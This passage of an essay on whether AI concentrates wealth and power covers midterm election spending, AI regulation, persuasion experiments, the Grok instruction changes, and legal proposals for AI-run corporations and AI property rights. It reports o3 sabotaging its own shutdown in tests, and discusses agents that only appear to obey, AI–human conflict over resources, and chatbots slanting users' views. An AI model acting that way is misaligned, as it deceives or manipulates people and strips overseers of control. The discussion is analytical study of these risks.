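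The result is bleaker if oligarchs compete for influence by paying politicians, because there is then no basic income. A one-third tax would cost the makers of the first ten goods, the necessities, $1.67 each per customer, or $16.67 in total, and bring the makers of the other two only $6.67, so the first group outbids the second. The makers of necessities would switch to blocking AI if they expected public pressure to force high taxes on them later. Saint-Paul also finds that a policy of blocking AI can win if owners value staying in business for its own sake, because AI without redistribution would close many of their firms.

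Under this model, the public therefore has little reason to rely on owners' self-interest. Whether people get a basic income depends on which owner decides, how much tax the state can collect and how politicians take money. Even in the friendly outcome, people have an income only as long as an oligarch allows it. Saint-Paul also assumes the oligarchs are too few for their own purchases to matter. If they wanted rockets and data centres that machines could build, they could trade with one another and do without a mass market.

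A related model, *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), finds that a basic income is easier to fund when a few firms control the most advanced AI, because price competition reduces the profits available to tax. Competition also makes goods cheaper, so people might need less support. But a government that relied on a monopoly's profits to pay its citizens would have a strong reason to protect the monopoly. Saint-Paul's lobbying result also shows that owners who can easily afford a basic income may still prevent one.

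### Money in the November 2026 elections

The US midterm elections were the first large test of the AI industry's political spending. Most of the money went through super PACs, political funds that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs, both funded heavily by the industry, supported different policies. The figures below are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

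| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the money not be used for elections. A donation with that condition can still free up other donors' money for campaigns.

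Leading the Future's success rate looks impressive mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. By late October, the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to Sledge. They concentrated on the primaries, where they spent $50.7 million. In the most expensive primary, for a seat in New York City, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. Because the side with less money won, the race is poor evidence that money decides elections. It still showed other lawmakers that writing an AI law could bring an expensive campaign against them.

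The AI industry's most conspicuous defeat in November was in South Carolina. The Leading the Future network spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to support Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, combined the two industries' spending and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The losing campaigns received $74.7 million and the winning ones $28.3 million. But cryptocurrency companies spent more than $64 million on the losing side of the Ohio Senate race. Excluding Ohio, more of the money went to winners than to losers.

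AI was only one of the causes. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses midterm elections and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Still, Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56% of voters told exit pollsters AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. In another exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. The economist Paul Krugman had suggested that AI might provoke a reaction against an existing American oligarchy.

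Brockman's experience is a small piece of evidence that employees have leverage. He had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again, but he withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected. OpenAI still needs those employees, and a company whose research staff were agents would be harder to embarrass.

The sums were also small for the people who paid them. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX sells the personal agent Grok Bot, spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks combined. A $100 billion fortune that returns 6% a year earns that much in less than a month, so somebody that rich can keep funding campaigns after losing many elections.

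### Influence between elections

A lobby can often get what it wants just by blocking legislation. A new federal law on AI generally has to pass the House, win 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, so 41 senators are enough to block it. This helps companies that prefer no regulation. It also makes it harder for companies to get state laws overridden, because a federal law that did so would need the same 60 votes.

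Donations don't guarantee support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. But NDTV Profit observes that access to lawmakers can still help weaken a bill. Few voters will read the subclause a lobbyist wants changed, so the public anger that decides an election may do little to protect that subclause.

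A government that runs on private AI depends on the company that supplies it. Suppose a tax office pays $200 million a year for agents, and replacing them would cost $1 billion and disrupt two years of tax collection. The supplier could raise its price a lot before the office switched, and a minister might hesitate to fine the company. Governments also have leverage, because they are large customers, can pass laws, and can take over a data centre in an emergency. The balance of power depends on whether officials can still do the work, or at least understand it, without the supplier's help.

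People who move between companies and government carry influence in both directions. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen's investment firm to advise the White House on AI in 2025. A government that hired nobody from the industry would struggle to regulate it, because much of the expertise is in those companies. But an official who hopes for a job at an AI company next year has a reason to regulate it lightly now, even if nobody offers a bribe. Agents could reduce the state's need for outside experts, if the state could trust whoever built them.

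### How far the laws bind

New York's law on the most advanced AI models, finalised in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A similar Californian law has applied since January 2026. Both require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so the reports will probably have more effect than the fines. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help.

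The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a model withdrawn from the EU market. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. In Goldstein and Salib's future, where AI companies earn margins of 1%, a 3% fine would equal three years' profit. The threat of such penalties can be enough to change a company's behaviour, though withdrawing a model would also hurt European governments and firms that depended on it.

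In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. It is expected to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the president's task force on AI, which links the investigation to an administration that has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation. Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. His concern has merit because rules that cost $50 million a year to follow would take 0.25% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

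The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, binds them much less. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee enforce the auditors' findings. Breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", carries no formal penalty. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, but they will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

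These dates make the accord easier to judge, and an audit may well catch a dangerous model. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and a company that falls behind a rival can legally leave. More importantly for oligarchy, the accord covers whether models hack into systems or help make weapons. A company could keep every promise in it while buying its competitors, funding half of Congress and building agents loyal to its founder. The state laws and the EU's rules on models also do little about who owns the companies or how the owners use their money.

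Voters are a stronger check than the accord, since politicians who ignore them lose their jobs. The November results suggest that the US would pass the reversal test for now, at least on questions that make people angry. But elections work only while officials accept the results and voters can still form and express their own views.

People also still have most of the leverage that comes from work. More than 150 million Americans have jobs, most US income still goes to labour, and in 2026 companies were scaling agents in only a few parts of their business. This doesn't disprove the second premise, which is about the future. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before machines can do everything. Workers in that projection would be well paid shortly before losing their leverage, so high employment is a reason to strengthen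 institutions early rather than wait.

### Whether the owners would keep control

The owners have gained so far, but an economy that doesn't need most people may not need its owners either. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast and complex for people to oversee, and they suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Owners could keep their shares and board seats while agents made every important decision. This would be gradual disempowerment rather than oligarchy, even if the owners didn't notice at first.

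Well-aligned agents would help their owners stay in charge. If agents only appear to obey, the owners lose power along with everyone else, and the owners who removed people from the process fastest are the most exposed. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* makes this point about a dictator, who after seizing power through AI would have to trust the AI with that power and would have few people left who could take it back.

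Competition could also cause owners to lose control, even if every agent followed its instructions. Suppose cautious owners review their agents' main decisions and earn 8% a year, while others review nothing and earn 10%. If the two groups start with equal wealth, the cautious owners still have 41% of the total after 20 years, a modest loss. But if growth is so fast that the returns are 50% and 100% instead, the cautious owners' share falls to 19% in five years. Most of them would probably stop reviewing decisions long before then.

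These scenarios assume that AI keeps improving without serious interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies the same assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment generally. A war over chips, a long technical plateau or a public revolt could interrupt that progress. Owners also have a strong interest in staying able to switch off their agents, and they could agree on common rules for human review, as banks accept common rules on reserves.

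Three owners could agree on such rules more easily than three thousand could. Competition protects customers and gives politicians more than one company to turn to, but it also discourages owners from slowing down to check what their agents are doing. A single dominant owner could take the time to check everything, but the public would then depend on that owner's judgement and willingness to give up power if voters asked.

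## How agents shape public opinion and values

Voters who don't make up their own minds can't keep rich companies in check. A personal agent that answers a household's questions about tax, drafts its letters to a councillor and picks its morning news has many chances to change what the household thinks. If a few companies built most of these agents, their owners could gain influence over public opinion without donating to any candidate.

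### Four routes to influence

Agents could change people's views in at least four ways.

- Persuasion: a campaign sets an agent to argue with voters.
- Selection: an agent decides which facts, sources and opinions its user sees.
- Suggested wording: an agent drafts a sentence, and the writer comes to agree with it.
- Changing norms: AI systems produce more and more of a society's culture, some of it for other AI systems, and people's idea of what is normal slowly shifts.

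The argument that this influence would help an oligarchy has four premises.

- Agents can change people's views.
- The changes last.
- The same few companies set the defaults for very many people.
- Competition and public scrutiny do not cancel the effect.

An agent's defaults are how it behaves when its user hasn't asked for anything different. Anyone with a budget can pay for persuasion, but selection, wording and norms depend mostly on the company that sets the defaults. Selection, wording and norms therefore matter more for oligarchy than persuasion does, although the largest experiments have been about persuasion.

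### What makes AI persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points more than a control group, and models also told to use facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points more. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

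Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than training. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would persuade a person most, and used it to choose among at least twelve replies from a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. A small party could therefore afford a very persuasive agent, although a fraudster could too.

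It is less clear whether agents persuade better when they have information about their target. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, personal information added only 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. But *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information, was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models little more than a questionnaire would reveal. A personal agent with access to ten years of its user's emails might be more persuasive, so these results are only weak reassurance.

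The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, suspects that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

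### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still about 4 points behind.

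The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans, because they could not paste in prepared answers as a real campaigner might.

The same team tested whether AI could also change what people do. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and AI increased it by 21 pence, compared with a chat about something else. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

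The effects on political attitudes also faded. When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The second premise is therefore only partly true of a single conversation, because only a small part of the change lasts.

Persuasive AI could spread power if it gave charities and local campaigners, for a few dollars, the kind of advocate that only rich organisations can hire now. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even with equal access, a model's supplier can favour one side by deciding what the model will argue for. The supplier could do this without making the model refuse outright. In their experiment, limiting the AI to short, slow replies made it 4.2 points less persuasive, so a model that argued at length for lower company taxes and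 briefly for higher ones could tilt a debate without making false claims.

### From the laboratory to an electorate

Rand and his colleagues also tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In 2025, similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposition voters by about 10 points. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and that about a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later.

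Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot and knew it would try to persuade them. Most voters have not agreed to this. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Even when the advertisement offered $1 for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

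In surveys of 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. They estimated that persuading a voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with advertising. But these estimates are based on advertisements keeping only 1% of their survey effect in real life, the lowest of twelve experts' guesses, and chatbots keeping all of theirs. The experts' median guess for advertisements was 14%. If that figure applied to both, persuading a voter would cost about $7 with advertising and $340 to $530 with a chatbot. A campaign that has to find its own audience would probably do better to buy advertisements.

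A company that provides personal agents already has an audience in the people who use them. Suppose that in an electorate of 10 million, its agent reaches one voter in ten and changes the votes of 2% of those it reaches. That is 20,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total. If they all switch from one main candidate to the other, the gap changes by 0.4 points, which matters only in a close race. If the agent reached half of all voters, the gap would change by 2 points. The effect is proportional to both reach and persuasiveness, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise, about how many people use the same company's agent.

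Repetition could also make a small effect matter, but only if enough of the effect lasts. If a company repeated the effort every year and 15% of the accumulated effect carried over each time, the total shift would never exceed 0.24% of voters. If 15% of each year's effect were instead permanent, the shift would reach 0.47% in the tenth year and keep growing. A follow-up of five to ten months is too short to distinguish between these cases. Later efforts might also have less effect if people tire of the argument, or more if they trust their agent more each year.

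Rival campaigns also offset one another. If another agent reached 8% of the same electorate and was equally persuasive for the other side, the net shift would fall from 0.2% to 0.04%. Offsetting works less well when one agent answers all of a household's questions than when campaigns compete in public, because a rival may never find out what the household was told.

### What the agent leaves out

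*Agentic Information Future*, a research programme at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, considers the possibility that agents will replace search engines and social media as the main gatekeepers of information. A search engine ranks sources but still shows several. An agent can merge them into one answer and smooth over their disagreements, which makes it harder for the user to see what is missing, as *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* points out. For example, if a household asked its agent whether a tax on capital would be a good idea, the agent could make the defensible point that such a tax may lower wages but leave out the argument that this matters less once most income comes from capital.

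Sally Hubbard, writing for the Open Markets Institute, asks how users could tell whether hidden commercial or political interests were filtering their news. A household that overpays for insurance because of the hidden commission can at least compare prices afterwards, but a one-sided summary leaves its reader with no similar record to check.

A slant in a chatbot's ordinary answers can change opinions even if nobody planned it. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Those who read GPT-4o's standard summaries expressed slightly more liberal opinions about the events than those who read Wikipedia's entries, although the researchers had not asked the model to persuade anyone. Daniel Karell, the senior author, says such effects could compound for people who often use chatbots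 to look up facts, though the experiment didn't test this.

Deliberate framing can have a similar effect. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people used a chatbot to help them decide whether to change US defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the choice around particular values chose significantly different budgets from those whose chatbot was neutral. Deliberately biased chatbots in a University of Washington experiment also often swayed people by changing how they framed a topic, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025).

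These studies support the first premise for selection as well as open persuasion. The effects of unplanned bias look small, but a provider might have tens of millions of users, and the bias can affect them even if they never agree to discuss politics.

### Suggested wording

An agent that helps people write can influence them while they think they are expressing their own views. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions in the posts, as 500 independent judges confirmed, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards.

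Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same in two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. By the time the work appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026, the team had also tried warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote. Scientific American reports that the warnings didn't help, and that even people who used none of the suggested text moved towards the AI's position. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That would be an eighth of the scale, roughly as large as the immediate effect of a conversation with a model trying hard to persuade.

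*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write alone search their memory for ideas. With an AI assistant, they spend more effort judging and extending its suggestions, so they may not think of points that it leaves out. Rejecting a suggestion does not undo this, because the writer has already spent time considering it instead of looking for another idea.

The surveys in these experiments came soon after the writing, so they are weak evidence that the changes last. The researchers also deliberately biased their assistants. But suggested wording could matter politically even if every writer's opinion returned to normal the next day. Suppose a thousand residents ask the same agent for help writing to the council about a new data centre, and it always suggests starting with jobs. The council would receive a thousand letters about jobs and might conclude that few people cared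 about water or noise. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats the effect of AI help on how readers perceive a writer's views as a problem in its own right.

### Slow change in norms

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) argues that culture has served people tolerably well partly because it needed people to create it, pass it on and live by it. Customs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems write much of a society's culture and other AI systems rank, summarise and reuse it, ideas can spread whether or not they are good for anyone.

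Some evidence suggests that AI makes writing more uniform. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) states its main finding in its title. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an earlier study in which the variety of the assistant's suggestions affected how similar the essays were. But uniform writing doesn't prove uniform values, and *When Stereotypes GTG* also notes that some attitudes, such as implicit biases, are hard to change for long.

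How far norms could drift depends on whether developers train new models on text that older models have influenced. Suppose an agent's default view is d points away from the average person's on some question, and each year people close a fraction f of the gap. If the default stays fixed, their total movement after t years is

d(1 − (1 − f)^t)

With d = 5 and f = 0.1, people move 3.3 points in ten years and 4.4 in twenty, and they never move more than 5. But if each year's model learns from what people now write and again ends up 5 points further in the same direction, the movement is

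f × d × t

which is 5 points after ten years and 10 after twenty, with no limit except the end of the scale. Real models probably don't keep such a steady distance from their training text. Still, a check that compared each model only with current opinion would find the same 5-point gap every year and miss the drift.

Norms of this kind could determine how people respond to concentrated power. People might come to think it normal for one company to run a city's services, or strange to question an agent's advice. But a drift in norms need not favour the owners of AI companies. The Yale researchers trace GPT-4o's liberal slant to its training, which may have picked up political leanings in the data, and not every owner would want that slant. Such a drift is closer to gradual disempowerment than to oligarchy unless an owner learns to steer it.

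### Agents that check the powerful

Agents could also weaken the influence of people who control information. A billionaire who buys a television channel can choose what it reports, but viewers' agents could compare each report with foreign newspapers, court records and official statistics, which few people have time to do every evening. Users of the social network X already ask Musk's chatbot Grok to join public political arguments, sometimes to check whether a post is true.

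Conversation with AI can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that such conversations durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A later study that Waldron describes found the same effect when people thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than the authority of a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which talking with AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet themselves.

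*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from the consensus among economists. ChatGPT tried to persuade them while remaining truthful, and partly succeeded. A warning that its training favoured the opposing party reduced the effect by 28%. Such warnings can therefore limit an agent's influence, though most of it survived in this case. They can also weaken useful corrections, so a media owner could protect false stories by telling the audience that every AI is biased. People who distrust AI already tend to see its fact-checks as biased, according to *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*.

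Costello and other researchers reported in 2026 that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. A public that relies on agents to check television channels and newspapers is better protected against media owners but more exposed to the agents' providers. It gains most if there are many providers and they are independent of those owners, and very little if one person controls both the agents and the media.

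### Who sets a model's values

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, rules out steering users towards an agenda of the model's own. Outsiders can judge the product against these rules, but publishing them does not prove that the company follows them, and the company can rewrite them.

The best-known cases of a company changing a model's political behaviour involve Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok began to mention claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began to publish the instructions. In July xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and within days it was praising Hitler. xAI withdrew the instruction and apologised. That month Grok also named misinformation as the biggest threat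 to Western civilisation. Musk publicly objected and promised to fix the answer, and a day later Grok named low birth rates instead, as The New York Times reported in September 2025.

The change over birth rates is the clearest evidence that an owner can alter a political answer for millions of users overnight. To do the same, a newspaper owner would have to persuade or replace journalists, some of whom might resign or talk to a competitor. But the public noticed all three changes, because they were crude and Grok answers many questions in public. A small shift in private conversations would be much harder to notice.

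An auditor could detect even a small slant introduced by an update. Suppose the update raises the share of answers that favour lower taxes on capital from 50% to 52%. An auditor with 10,000 answers from each version would detect the change about four times out of five. The test would cost $1,000 at the 5 cents a conversation that Chen and colleagues paid. But it would show only that the model had changed, not which version was fair. It could also miss a slant that appears only when an agent knows its user well. *Playing with the dials of belief* warns that outsiders can see little of how providers choose their settings or how often they change them.

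Vargiu and Nai expect future campaign rules to require developers to disclose what they train their models to do, require that people be told when they are talking to AI, and limit political outreach. Telling people they are talking to AI would probably achieve little by itself, since in Chen and colleagues' experiment a chatbot that said it was an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Disclosing what models are trained to do would help more, because auditors could compare a company's aims with its model's answers.

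Users can also switch to another agent, since there are dozens of developers. This limits crude bias, but it is a much weaker check on bias that users don't notice, and most participants in the co-writing experiments didn't notice any. A household that would lose $100 by switching agents is unlikely to do so because of a bias it hasn't noticed.

People might instead choose agents that share their politics, as many choose newspapers. No single owner could then sway the whole electorate, which would help keep power dispersed. But the warning about bias worked by making people think the model favoured the other party. Users would not suspect this of an agent they regard as on their side, so each owner might have less influence over the country but more over their own users.

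## Agents that hold property in their own name

The agents described so far own nothing. When a household's agent buys insurance, the policy belongs to the household, and when a company's agents earn a profit, the company keeps it. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, expect most agents to remain assets whose work benefits their owners. Some legal scholars think the law should instead let agents hold property and make contracts. They argue that this would make agents easier to govern and could create many centres of power where there would otherwise be a few companies.

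The proposals differ in who keeps the money. Under one, AI systems would run registered companies that humans own, so a few people could still become oligarchs by owning many of these companies. Under the other, AI systems would keep what they earn, and the danger is closer to gradual disempowerment because much of the wealth might no longer belong to humans.

### How an A-corp would work

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start with the problem of identifying which AI did something. They imagine a household that asks its agent to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

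Their solution is the A-corp, short for algorithmic corporation. It is a registered legal entity that AI agents run, that holds property and makes contracts, and that others can sue. It would work like this:

1. A person registers the A-corp and discloses that they own it. A later change of owner takes effect only when it appears in the public record.
2. The A-corp holds money and other property in its own name, separately from the owner's.
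3. The owner gives an AI manager a master key, a secret code that signs the A-corp's decisions. The manager can issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents. One copy might be able to read the network settings, and another to approve purchases of up to $100.
4. Anyone who deals with the A-corp checks the signature against a public registry, which takes a fraction of a second.
5. Every signed act binds the A-corp, even if a minor agent misused its token. The A-corp pays any damages from its own assets, and the owner normally loses no more than they invested.

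Little of this needs new technology. Web browsers already check sites' identities in a similar way billions of times a day, and Wyoming and Tennessee legally recognise organisations governed by software. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents to use A-corps for public dealings. Customers can protect themselves by refusing to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no such choice.

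An AI manager has good reason to share its powers carefully. If it gives the master key to an agent with different goals, that agent can legally spend all of the A-corp's money. A manager that wants to book a flight to Istanbul might let an agent that prefers Copenhagen compare taxi prices, but not buy tickets. A-corps whose managers misjudge this run out of money for compute and stop operating. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent goals, however many AI systems they contain. Fines would then influence them, because an A-corp needs money whatever its goals are.

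This selection rewards A-corps for keeping and increasing their resources, whether they do so by serving the public or by cornering a market. Limited liability could also favour large owners. Suppose someone owns 1,000 A-corps with $10,000 each, and each has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage. On average ten of them will, and their victims will lose $10 million but recover only $100,000. A single company with the same $10 million could have paid in full. Arbel and colleagues note that courts can already hold owners liable for giving a company too little capital, and want courts to use such powers aggressively.

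### Where the returns would go

Arbel and colleagues anticipate the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate wealth and create an AI oligarchy. They reply that the returns to automation will "flow somewhere", and that without A-corps there is a good chance they will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. They add that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that humans would keep the vote. They also argue that a great many A-corps would benefit from trade and a stable legal order, so they would have reason to act together against any that went rogue.

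Asking for a comparison is fair, but the reply works only if A-corps would send the returns to different people. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from agents that it runs itself. If it moves them into 1,000 A-corps that earn $10 million each, it can collect the same $10 billion in dividends. The move adds a thousand legal entities without creating a new centre of power. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it down.

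A-corps could spread ownership if they let people own businesses they couldn't run themselves. But they reduce the skill needed to own a business much more than they reduce the advantage of having capital. A nurse with $2,000 might own a small online shop whose AI manager works while she is at the hospital, but an investor with $2 billion could start a million such shops with the same AI manager.

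The claim that the returns would otherwise go to a few companies also fits poorly with Goldstein and Salib's earlier argument, in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, that competition will keep AI companies' profits thin. *How to Count AIs* cites that argument and accepts that it is uncertain who will receive the gains. If competition keeps profits thin, A-corps have less concentration to prevent. If profits are high because, for example, one company dominates the supply of chips, A-corps would have to buy computing power at that company's price.

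The case for taxing A-corps is stronger in one respect, because the registry would help a tax office find both the assets and their owner. Arbel and colleagues add that taxes may discourage AI systems less than people, since AI may have no clear sense of leisure. But the human owner still decides whether to invest, so the usual objections to capital taxes apply.

Owners could also register their A-corps abroad. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who wants to ban businesses run by algorithms, fears that such businesses would move to the least regulated countries. Arbel and colleagues answer that a large country can make registration a condition of access to its markets and to compute. This condition works only while the government is stronger than those it taxes. If five companies owned the data centres, the government would need them to obey it before it could collect taxes from everyone else,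 including from A-corps that the five companies owned.

Voters could bar AI from critical sectors, or let A-corps grow only if they had a good record. These powers protect people only if elections still decide policy once most people's work is no longer needed, which is one of the main points in dispute. A-corps might also claim the right that US corporations have to spend unlimited sums on independent campaigning. Even if the law stopped them, their owners could take dividends and donate the money themselves.

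### Many companies, one model

A thousand A-corps can check one another only if they don't all go wrong together. If they run on copies of one model, they may make the same mistake at the same moment without exchanging a message. Suppose that n companies make errors of similar size, and that the correlation between any two companies' errors is ρ. Averaged across the economy, their errors cancel out only as well as those of

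n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent companies would. With 1,000 A-corps, a correlation of 0.01 leaves the equivalent of 91 independent companies. A correlation of 0.1 leaves ten, and 0.5 leaves two. The correlations are invented, but even a weak shared tendency removes most of the benefit of large numbers.

Copies might also cooperate on purpose. Arbel and colleagues describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies, but the warning might equally have made the shutdown sound more final.

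Copies of a model also don't always act together, particularly if they have different instructions. The five sellers in Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments ran on the same model but largely failed to keep prices up. A shared model still gives its developer unusual power, because one update could change the behavior of all 1,000 A-corps overnight.

### AI systems that keep what they earn

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) proposes giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. The main aim is to prevent a war between humans and AI. The law now treats AI systems as property that a company can switch off or retrain. A capable system with goals of its own would therefore have reason to attack first, and humans who understood this would have reason to attack before it did. The proposed rights would let humans and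 AI systems trade with each other, and both sides would lose the benefits of that trade if they fought.

In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect to get 40% of the resources on average by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. When one side is much stronger, the weaker side can safely hold much less. If the AI side had a 90% chance of winning the same war, it could expect 72% from fighting, so humans couldn't safely hold more than 28%. If the AI side had a 99% chance and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, humans could safely hold about 2%.

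Continuing trade makes peace worth more than this calculation implies. Salib and Goldstein compare a powerful AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI that was short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better. An AI that was short of energy would not, because people need energy too.

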